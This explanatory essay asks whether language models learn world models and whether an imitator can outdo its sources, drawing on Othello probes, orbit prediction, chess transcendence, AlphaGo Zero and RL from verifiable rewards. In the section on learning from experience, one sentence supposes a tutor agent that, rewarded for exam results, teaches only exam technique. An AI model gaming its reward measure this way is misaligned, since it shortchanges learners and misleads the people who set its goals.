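A probe might find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity to change the colour of a single disc, as read by the probe. If the model relied on this internal board, its predictions should have changed to suit the altered position, and they did. Across 1,000 positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, while the original predictions would have averaged 2.68. The method worked even on boards that no legal game could produce.

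Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that a much simpler probe could recover the board state if it was trained to label pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's" instead of black or white. The model's representation of the board was simple, but researchers had first looked for a different one.

Li and colleagues use "world model" to mean an understandable internal model of the process that produces the data. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines it as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves its structure, so a move that turns one board into another should also turn the representation of the first board into that of the second. By either definition, the Othello model is good evidence for Sutskever's view, since it recovered the board from text that listed only moves. But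 Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves determines the board exactly, while a recipe does not determine how the food smells.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a stricter standard by examining what a model does when it learns a new task from a few examples. If the right answer in the new task depends only on the board, a model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two series of moves that lead to the same board, and should usually distinguish series that lead to different boards. On this test, a network trained to predict Othello moves did no better than one that had not been trained on any games. It tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

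These results are compatible. A model can track the board well enough to name a legal move without using that information for anything else, much as someone can know a route by heart but be unable to draw a map of it.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planets. They trained a network on 10 million simulated series of observations, each from a different solar system, to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is an exact fit. They then trained it further to give the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

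F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The researchers checked that their method could succeed. When a simpler predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

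*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this failure to how Vafa's team encoded positions. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each a separate token, so the network began with no information that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501. Even after training, it had only a rough map of where the intervals were, which makes distances hard to calculate. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead, added noise in training so that the network would learn to cope with small errors, and varied how many past positions it could see.

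With 100 past positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from the network almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the result was reversed, and the probe could read the force with an R² of about 0.999. The reason is visible in the usual approximation for the next position:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt², with a(t) = −GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

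Here r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass, a(t) is the planet's acceleration due to the sun's gravity and Δt is the time between observations. For example, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only the last two positions needs something like this calculation, but with a hundred positions it can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

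The network with the longer history also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse over the law of gravity. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law would still work with the new mass, but the old ellipse would be wrong. No training orbit included such an event, just as Bhatia's puzzle solver almost never saw a board one move from the end.

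Liu and colleagues conclude that a world model must predict well but must also capture the mechanism that generates the data. Their network captured it only because they knew enough physics to limit its input to two positions. They also knew what to probe for, and the network did not output an equation.

The networks that missed Newton's law of gravity were trained only on simulated orbits, not on anything people had written. Their data recorded the planets' positions very precisely, so more detailed data won't necessarily give a model a deeper theory. But Newton's law also covers tides and falling apples, and a network trained only on orbits gains nothing from that wider scope. A model trained on text about everything might benefit more from general rules.

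### Rating a rose

The concept of a rose has no correct description to compare a model against, as an Othello board does, so researchers compare models with people. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* holds that informed people can still disagree about how much human concepts depend on the senses. If concepts learned with and without grounding did not measurably differ, there would be little reason to insist on grounding.

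Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared existing ratings by people of about 4,400 English words with ratings by language models given similar instructions. Some ratings concerned qualities such as how pleasant a thing is. Others concerned how much people experience it through each sense, or how much they use the hands, feet, mouth or other parts of the body in dealing with it. The models' ratings agreed well with people's on features such as pleasantness, less well on the senses, and least on bodily action.

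This is what we would expect if text loses information about sensation and action. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) argue in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that comparing text-only models with people also helps distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses. If a text-only model matches people on some feature, people could have learned that feature from language alone.

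But Xu's study measures whether models associate words with the senses as people do, which is closer to testing for human-like thought than for a correct model of the world. A botanist with no sense of smell might rate "rose" differently from other raters and still know more about roses than they do. The gap may also exist partly because models have knowledge that their ratings don't reflect. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which Wu and colleagues trained models on some of the human ratings, and the models' ratings of other words improved substantially. Perhaps the models had already learned much of the information from text, or perhaps they got it from the ratings, which draw on people's sensory experience.

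### Pictures, video and robots

The obvious remedy is to train on more than text, which developers have done for years. Browning and LeCun's claim is about systems trained on language alone, so it no longer applies to most leading models. In Xu's study, the models trained on both images and text were closer to people on features related to vision. Those models also differed from the others in other ways, so training on images may not be the only reason.

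Pictures don't solve the whole problem. GPT-6 Astra can process images, yet it does far worse than people on Humanity's Sixth Sense, and in FriendBench the picture helped people but didn't raise the top model score. A camera captures what the eye receives, but not which part of the scene matters. A writer has usually already chosen what matters, which may be why models learn so much from text even though it contains far less detail than video.

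Video adds motion, but a model trained on it can have the same weakness as one trained on the orbit data. In a 2025 study, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls and other shapes that moved and collided according to simple laws. The generators did very well on situations like those in training but badly outside that range, even when the researchers made them larger. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, and relied on colour more than shape. If all the squares in training were one colour and all the balls another, a ball in the squares' colour could turn into a square.

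Bender and Koller's evidence about children also suggests that watching isn't enough to learn a language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. In another study, babies learning English picked up the distinctions between Mandarin sounds from brief play with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. Television combines pictures with speech, but the children needed someone who responded to them and attended to the same things. This makes it more likely that the important thing missing from text is interaction rather than images, though it doesn't prove that a machine with far more data would fail as the children did.

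Robots can act, and LeCun has tried his own remedy on them. V-JEPA 2 (2025), built by a team at Meta that included him, first learned to predict hidden parts of videos, using more than a million hours of footage from the internet. The team then trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to predict the results of an arm's movements. Given a picture of the goal, it chose actions by comparing their predicted results with that picture. It could pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen, although it often failed to grasp a box. Passive video taught it a good deal, and a small amount of data about action made that knowledge usable, much as a few examples had fixed the directions on Patel and Pavlick's grid. Kneading dough is much harder than picking up a cup, but nothing in the result suggests that machines can't learn such skills.

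Data from cameras and robot arms captures little of the thinking that people don't write down. A video of the mathematician's week would mostly show her at a desk, crossing things out. Her discarded calculations would help a model more, if she had kept them. Without them, the model would have to make its own wrong attempts at the problem and have some way of finding out that they were wrong.

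## Whether an imitator can surpass the people it imitates

Pretraining involves no such attempts. Many conclude that a model trained only to predict what people wrote can never outdo them:

1. Training pushes the model to match what people write.
2. A model that matched it perfectly would perform exactly as those people do.
3. So imitation alone can't produce a model that beats the best of them.

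No real model imitates people perfectly, but that seems only to make it less likely to surpass them, since we expect a flawed copy to be worse than the original. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same concern about methods that assume an expert's behaviour is the best possible, describing the resulting systems as "fundamentally constrained" by that assumption.

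An imperfect copy of a person's judgement can be more accurate than the person. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell from personality test results which patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each psychologist's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. Most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they copied. Much of what the formulas failed to copy was inconsistency, since a psychologist may read the same results differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer.

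### Predicting a text and writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objects to the first line of the argument. He points out that a model is trained to predict the next word of a particular text, rather than to produce something a person might have written, and that this can be much harder than writing the text was.

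Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their prime factors, and one line reads 8,633, 89, 97. Whoever made the list could choose 89 and 97 first and multiply them, but the model has to predict 89 from 8,633. This is manageable with small numbers. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer can still multiply them instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for it to recover them from the product.

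Yudkowsky gives a similar example with hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short scrambled string, and a good one is practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can publish the hash of a sentence followed by the sentence. To predict the sentence from the hash, a model would have to reverse the function.

More ordinary texts are also harder to predict than to write. A model has to predict the results section of a scientific paper without running the experiment. It has to predict the mathematician's definition for the unending series, which took her a week to find, with a fixed and fairly small amount of computation per token. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make. A tired writer makes a slip without effort, but predicting that slip requires knowing the writer very well. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays a person less clever than she is.

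Some text records abilities that no person has. People have posted many games between chess engines on the web, and these engines play far better than any human. Predicting their moves perfectly would require playing at an engine's level. The web also contains readings from telescopes and weather stations, whose accuracy doesn't depend on the uploader's intelligence.

These examples also count against the second line of the argument. A perfect predictor writing whole pages from scratch would produce the same mixture of good and bad pages that people do, but a user can also supply the beginning of a page and have it continue. If someone types a large number and asks for its factors, a perfect predictor has to factor the number, which the person who wrote the list avoided doing.

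The commenter who criticizes Yudkowsky's post in the most detail accepts that the task of predicting text isn't capped at human level, but denies that a task's difficulty shows what a learner will learn from it. People who try hard to predict lottery numbers, which is impossible, don't gain superhuman powers. Another commenter imagines playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who reveals each move in advance, in code. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a player can win a third of the time without learning anything about codes.

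Training probably fails on hashes. It improves a model in small steps, each of which has to lower the loss a little, and a good hash function is designed so that partly understanding it gives no partial success. A third commenter predicts that a model asked to write a hash and then its source text will write some random-looking characters followed by an unrelated sentence. A person with a computer would choose the sentence first and then compute its hash. The imitator does worse than the people it imitates here because it has to write in the order of the page, which didn't constrain their thinking.

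Yudkowsky told the main critic that he was only rebutting the claim that imitating text can't make a model smarter than the text. His examples do rebut it. They show that the training objective still rewards improvement beyond human ability, which removes one reason to believe in a ceiling. But whether a particular model surpasses human ability depends on its design, its data and whether small steps in training lead in that direction. The network that learned to track an Othello board from lists of moves had such steps available for its task.

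He also says it would be surprising if models came to think as humans do, because their task is so different. The critic replies more cautiously that the easiest way to predict a systematic mistake may be to repeat the reasoning that led the person to make it, while random mistakes are seldom worth the effort of predicting. Prediction could therefore make a model's thinking more human-like in some places and less so in others.

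Writing text also differs from predicting it. During pretraining, the text so far always comes from the data, but a model that writes has to continue from its own words. A reader's comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes Yann LeCun's argument that small errors therefore build up. If a model commenting on a chess game writes that a player has lost the queen when it is still on the board, the model continues as if this were true and makes more errors. With one fatal error per thousand tokens on average, only about 37% of thousand-token texts would avoid one. This calculation assumes that errors are never corrected. People often notice that they have misread a move and correct themselves, and a model can learn to do this too. Current models can complete long mathematical arguments, although their training goes beyond imitation.

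### The average of the experts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out the conditions under which an imitator beats its sources. They call anyone who supplied data an expert, however bad that person is at the task. Suppose there are k experts, and fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. Each expert is equally likely to have answered any question in the data. With unlimited data and no limit on what the model can represent, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss belongs to the average of the experts:

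f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x), summed over the experts i = 1, …, k

Now let r(x, y) be the score for answering x with y, and let R(f) be the average score of someone who answers according to f. Transcendence means that the trained model, f̂, scores higher than the best expert:

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

A model can't surpass the best expert it imitates if the software picks answers with exactly the probabilities the model has learned. The model's score is then the average of the experts' scores, and an average is never higher than the largest number in it. For example, a model that imitates three experts who score 60%, 70% and 80% will score 70%. The imitation argument is therefore correct under these assumptions, and the model even falls a little short of the limit the argument sets, because it matches the average expert rather than the best one.

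But the software doesn't have to pick answers that way. With low-temperature sampling, it favours the most probable answer more strongly. Take a question with four possible answers and an expert who is right 70% of the time and gives each of the three wrong answers 10% of the time. A perfect imitator learns these four probabilities. Halving the usual temperature setting squares each of them and then rescales them so that they add up to 1:

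0.7² / (0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.49 / 0.52 ≈ 0.94

The imitator is now right 94% of the time. At the lowest temperature, it always gives its most probable answer and is right every time, though nobody ever showed it a better performance than 70%. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula for temperature, but it has the same lower limit.)

This works like a vote. The right answer gets the most votes because the mistakes are scattered over the other three. If the experts make the same mistake, the vote goes the other way. Suppose that four of ten experts always give the right answer and the other six all give the same wrong one. The model learns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and lowering the temperature now makes it worse:

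| How the software picks an answer | One expert, scattered mistakes | Ten experts, six with the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| With the learned probabilities | 70% right | 40% right |
| With the probabilities squared and rescaled | 94% right | 31% right |
| Always the most probable answer | 100% right | 0% right |

In the second case, four of the experts are perfect, but the imitator gets everything wrong. Popular misconceptions are like this, because the people who repeat them have usually learned them from each other.

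Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperatures produce transcendence exactly when always giving the model's top answer would beat the best expert. They describe two situations where this is true. In one, a single expert knows the right answers but sometimes answers at random. In the other, each expert knows one area and guesses at random elsewhere, and the test covers more than one area. Random guesses are spread evenly across the possible answers, so the expert who knows the right answer makes it the top answer.

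### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, where ratings measure skill fairly well. They took games from Lichess, a free chess site, and trained small language models to continue the written record of a game. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers did not give the models the rules or show them a board. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against the engine Stockfish at three of its weaker settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

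With the temperature close to zero, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, although the first was nearer 1450 in one analysis. A player rated 450 points above an opponent should score over 90% against them, so the first model had clearly surpassed the players it imitated. Neither model did so at the ordinary temperature, as the theory predicts.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This makes sense if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and occasionally make one that loses the game. They blunder in different ways and at different times, so the software avoids many of the blunders by following the most common choice in each position.

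The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was less varied. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, these players agreed with one another more than players in the weaker groups did. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player who makes extra mistakes at random. The difference between 1500 and 2000 players seems instead to be knowledge that the 1500 players lack, and a vote among them won't supply it. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the comparison leaves out most positions in the middle of the game, which occur only once in the data.

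The models that surpassed their sources still played only moderately well by the standards of Lichess, where new players start with a rating of 1500. The result shows that an imitator can beat everyone it learned from, but it gives no reason to expect a model trained on grandmasters' games to discover strategies that grandmasters don't know. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

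### Selecting and combining

The theorem against plain sampling assumes that everyone is equally likely to have answered any question, but lawyers write more about law than plumbers do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and distinguishes three ways in which an imitator can beat its sources. It can cancel their errors, as in chess, follow the right person on each subject, or combine what different people know.

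They tested all three on facts about invented people, companies and places, so that the facts couldn't have been in a model's earlier training data. They trained a language model on paragraphs of simple sentences written by simulated experts, then asked it to complete facts. In the test of cancelling errors, each of 100 experts knew a random fifth of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. At the ordinary temperature, the model's accuracy stayed near 20%. At low temperature, it was over 80%, because about twenty experts agreed on the truth about any fact, while the other eighty held many different false beliefs.

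Selecting the right expert doesn't require a low temperature. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test divided equally between the fields, each scores 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text about their own field, a model that samples plainly from what it learned about either field is right with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

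It therefore scores 78% and beats them both. If they wrote equal amounts about everything, the model would score 60%. If each wrote mostly about the field they didn't know, it would score 42%. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues state the condition as

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here rₐ(x) is expert a's average score on question x, g(a | x) is the share of the text on x that a wrote, and E is the average over the test. The expression is positive if experts who know more about a question also tend to write more about it.

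In the experiment on selection, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model answered almost everything correctly when there were enough experts and they kept mainly to what they knew. Its accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, described the same effect earlier and noted its weakness. The mechanism that lets a model answer questions about water like a hydrologist also makes it answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. He observed that GPT-4, when asked, described the supposed traits of Virgos matter-of-factly. Similarly, the people who write most about conspiracy theories may well know the least about them.

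The third route, combining knowledge, is the only one that produces answers no expert could have given. Suppose one expert knows that Dalen Orvik works for a company called Marrow, and another knows that Marrow has its head office in Tessary. Neither can name the city where Orvik's employer has its head office. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts of this kind, together with 80,000 examples of two facts joined by an expert who knew both. They then asked it to join facts known to different experts.

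The model answered 34% of these questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the place that occurs most often with head offices, would have scored about 20%. The model could recall nearly all the single facts, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them. More examples of joined facts steadily improved the score, and varying the wording of the single facts raised it to 37%. When the researchers let the model write down the middle step, the name of Orvik's employer, it scored over 60%.

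Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the middle step turns the problem into two easier ones, each of which some expert could answer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had asked whether models do their most useful thinking in order to predict what people would write, or by writing it themselves. On this small task, writing out the middle step worked much better. That suggests the model's advantage over any single expert came largely from having all the experts' knowledge and using a step-by-step method that people also use.

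The text in these experiments was much tidier than text on the web. The sentences followed fixed patterns, and in the test of combining knowledge the experts never wrote anything false. The experiments still show that the three effects are real and separate, and that each benefits from a different kind of variety in the sources. Cancelling requires people who make different mistakes, selection requires people who know different things, and combination requires many examples of how facts fit together.

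### Tasks that people can't demonstrate

*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, September 2026) describes a robotics experiment that seems at first to go further. It used three tasks that people steering a robot through virtual-reality controllers completed in at most one attempt out of ten, so an ordinary imitator would have had almost no successful demonstrations to copy. The robot had to carry a plate of eight small tomatoes without spilling them, pass a marker from one hand to the other and stand it on end, and pour wine into a glass held in its other hand.

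The operators could still say what went wrong. Song and colleagues had an AI coding agent write *guardrails*, short programs that altered a command if it was likely to cause a failure. The agent revised them after each round. In one round with the marker, the hand got it upright in nine of ten attempts but then knocked it over while letting go. The next version kept the hand still while the fingers opened, then let it move only slowly upwards. With the best guardrails, operators succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts. Robots trained to imitate the recordings, using the same guardrails, succeeded in 70% of attempts with the tomatoes and 60% in each of the other two tasks.

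The robots did far better than the unaided operators, but no better than the operators did with the guardrails. The robots copied demonstrations produced by a person and a program working together, and this combination surpassed the person working alone. The comparison with unaided operators also makes the robots look more capable than they are, because most people can carry a plate of tomatoes with their own hands, and the operators struggled because they had to use clumsy controls.

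The experiment does illustrate one way around the limits of imitation. People could describe a failure they couldn't avoid, and the guardrails turned that knowledge into better examples. An imitator can also learn from failed attempts. Training on all the recordings, including failures that the guardrails had partly corrected, worked better than training only on the successes.

### Beating the best person on every question

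Cunningham distinguishes four standards for judging whether an imitator is better than the people it learned from. The weakest is to make smaller errors than people typically do. A second is to beat the average of everyone's answers, and a third is to beat the best single person. The highest is to beat, on each question, whoever is best at that question.

The distinction matters because a model can beat every individual while knowing only things that somebody already knew. The model that imitates the lawyer and the cryptographer beats them both over the whole test, but it does worse than the lawyer on a question of law. Cunningham thinks that reducing noise and combining specialities are enough to meet the first three standards. To meet the highest, he thinks a model would need to fill gaps between what different people know, start from better assumptions than people do, or use knowledge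 that people have but can't put into words.

Filling in gaps is close to what Abreu and colleagues call combining. In 2023 Cunningham couldn't find a clear example of a question that a language model answered accurately and no person could. He offered some examples that came close, such as a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular episode of a television show. He also cited evidence that GPT-3 did fairly well in Catalan, which made up about 0.02% of its training text. The model could presumably answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could, because it had learned the answers from text in other languages.

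A model with better assumptions than the people it imitates could find patterns they missed. Suppose that astronomers recorded a planet's position for years without noticing a pattern in its movements, and a model trained on their records finds it. Cunningham notes that a user might have to ask in the right way. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model may answer as an astronomer of the time would, but it may give the true position when continuing a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". The networks that predicted simulated orbits accurately without Newton's law show that good predictions needn't come with an explanation.

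Unspoken knowledge is the third possibility. An experienced editor may be able to tell which of two titles will sell more books without being able to say why. A program that had learned to copy her judgement could apply it to a million titles and pick the best. It would then produce something better than she could, using only what it had learned from her. But the copy may also rate some of the million titles highly by mistake, and the search will tend to find those too.

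### Whether any of this is depth

Cancelling errors produces no new concepts or questions, so it adds no depth. The right move was already the most common one in the position, and the model only plays it more consistently than people. That consistency is still useful. Someone who always made the best decision they were capable of would be formidable in most jobs, although their decisions would all be of a kind that people were already making.

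Selecting whom to imitate on each subject adds breadth. A model that answers like a lawyer about law and like a cryptographer about codes combines more knowledge than either has. It can exceed the average writer's depth on every subject, and perhaps the best writer's on most subjects, without exceeding what people have reached collectively.

Combining knowledge comes closest to depth. In a well-known human example from 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a connection between two groups of medical papers. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers go cold and white, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Hardly anybody had read both. Swanson used these published findings to form a new hypothesis, that fish oil might help these patients, and a later trial gave it some support.

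In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each question specified which facts to combine. A model asked for the head office of Orvik's employer only has to look up the employer and then its office. Swanson had no such question to guide him when he connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. A million facts can form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them pointless, so most of his achievement lay in recognising that this pair was worth considering. The two-fact test doesn't measure this ability to recognise what matters. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery.

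A pure imitator also has difficulty with new ideas. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move, and most geologists rejected this until the 1960s. If a model were trained on what geologists wrote in the 1920s, and one in a hundred of them had agreed with Wegener, plain sampling would produce his view in about one answer in a hundred. Squaring the probabilities would reduce that to about one in ten thousand, and always taking the top answer would reduce it to zero. A user could still get a good case for moving continents by asking for one, but would already have to think the idea worth asking about. Low-temperature sampling suppresses both Wegener's theory and a beginner's blunder in chess because few people chose them. To keep the theory and drop the blunder, a system needs some evidence about which is right, other than how often people chose each.

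## Learning from results instead of human examples

A system can get such evidence by trying things and seeing what happens. In training on verifiable rewards, for example, a mechanical check scores the system's own attempts. A chess system trained this way comes to play a move more or less often depending on whether it wins games, however common the move is among human players.

### AlphaGo Zero

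In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international Go titles, four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. The next year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

AlphaGo Zero has a network that takes in a position and gives two outputs. One is a probability, pₐ, for each move a. The other, v, is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random parameters, so its first games are nonsense. It improves by repeating four steps:

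1. Before each move, a search looks ahead 1,600 times. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, but it also tries neglected ones.
2. The program picks its move according to how often the search chose each one. These shares, πₐ, usually favour much stronger moves than the network's first guesses.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
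4. Training brings the network's guesses closer to the search's choices, and its forecasts closer to the results.

In symbols, training lowers

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ, summed over the moves a

plus a small penalty for large parameters. The second term is a cross-entropy loss, as in pretraining, but here the network learns to predict the result of its own search instead of a person's choice. Suppose that the network gives a move a probability of 10%, and that the search discovers the move captures a group and picks it 60% of the time. Training then pushes the 10% towards 60%. A better network makes the next search better too, so the program always has a slightly stronger player than itself to imitate.

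After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to none. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used much the same method but had started by learning from human games.

Silver and his co-workers also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day, so the stronger player was the one less like people. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later favored previously unknown variations. It also learned surprisingly late about ladders, simple chases across the board that people learn as beginners.

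Scientific American quoted a DeepMind blog post that called the method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That fairly describes how the program chose its moves, but people still supplied a good deal. Silver and colleagues say it was given the rules, a scoring method, and the knowledge that the board is a grid and that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. People also designed the network and the search.

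The rules matter most, because they let the program try any move freely and find out for certain who won. Go also helps because one side always wins when a program plays against itself, so there is something to learn at every level of skill. Few problems outside games have these advantages. Even in Go, self-play can leave weaknesses, such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones.

### The case for experience

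In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI should return to this kind of learning. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They think imitation can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't exceed them in many important fields, because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs aren't in any existing text. They also say that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the data that could improve a strong system.

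Silver and Sutton argue that expert ratings don't solve the problem if the expert judges a proposal before anyone has tried it. They call this prejudgement and say it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on a system, because the system can't learn a strategy whose value the expert fails to see. They want rewards based on what actually happened, though people can still provide them. For example, someone who eats a cake and says it was delicious is reporting a result, while a chef who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be delicious is prejudging it.

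They support this with a thought experiment. An AI that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. They conclude that a system that can't do this becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

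Some discoveries, however, have come from existing results. Kepler found his laws in observations that Tycho Brahe had already made, and Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome by reading published research. Text contains the results of many experiments whose implications nobody has worked out, so a system might go somewhat beyond current human knowledge without doing any experiments. It would still need a way to find out which of its new ideas were right.

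Learning from results is difficult in practice because most experience is slow and expensive to gather. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days, while an agent trying to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, one of Silver and Sutton's examples, might wait years to learn whether a policy had worked. They acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind did well on closed problems with exact rewards, but that this success did not extend to open-ended ones. They suggest combining measurements such as heart rate or exam results into a reward, and adjusting the combination when users are dissatisfied. But people then have to notice when the measurements go wrong, for example when a tutor rewarded for exam results teaches only exam technique.

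Sutton also criticizes language models themselves. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes a talk in which he showed a video of an infant crawling and examining toys. He said the infant was producing new knowledge from experience, and that language models still can't do this. In an interview later that year, he told Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen.

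Patel replied that imitation and experience work together, because imitation makes a model good enough for trial and error to succeed. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that a newborn zebra can run within hours, so it hasn't learned to run by trial and error from nothing. Much of that ability comes from evolution, and Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

Sutton's description fits base models well, but it fits less well once a model writes programs and is trained on whether they run. That training also gives the model information about what will happen, although only in the narrow domain of programs and tests.

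### Language models that learn from checks

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero. To make it, researchers trained a base model on mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests, without showing it any demonstrations. The model received one reward for a correct result and another, weighted equally, for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

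The model's answers also grew longer, and it went back over its own steps more often, although the training didn't directly reward either. The mechanical check made the model better at mathematics but didn't reward it for writing as people do, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore began training its main product, R1, on several thousand readable examples.

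DeepSeek's training method compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two out of sixteen attempts are correct, each of those two has an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the others about −0.4. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the very problems that lie beyond its abilities. It also learns nothing from problems it always solves. This agrees with a controlled study that *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*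 (2026) cites, which found that such training works best on problems that are neither already solved nor impossible.

R1-Zero needed pretraining to get started, because a network with random parameters would never solve a competition problem by accident. It also needed problems of the right difficulty, whereas AlphaGo Zero played against itself and so always had an equally strong opponent.

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, tries to recreate that advantage. A single language model invents small programming tasks and also solves them. The tasks involve predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. The model gets no reward for inventing a task that it always solves or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is one minus its success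 rate, so tasks that it solves only occasionally earn the most.

Models trained this way did slightly better on average, on tests of mathematics and programming, than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had collected. But the "zero" in the names of these systems means something different each time:

| System | What it starts from | Where the tasks come from | What checks the result |
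|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random parameters | A game people invented | The rules of the game |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A base model pretrained largely on human text | Problems people chose | Known answers and tests |
| Absolute Zero | A model pretrained largely on human text | The model, within three types people chose | A Python interpreter, which people wrote |

Both language models began with a great deal of human knowledge. They may have learned something new from the checks, or they may only have learned to use that knowledge better.

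### New abilities or more reliable ones

To tell these apart, researchers usually give a model many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

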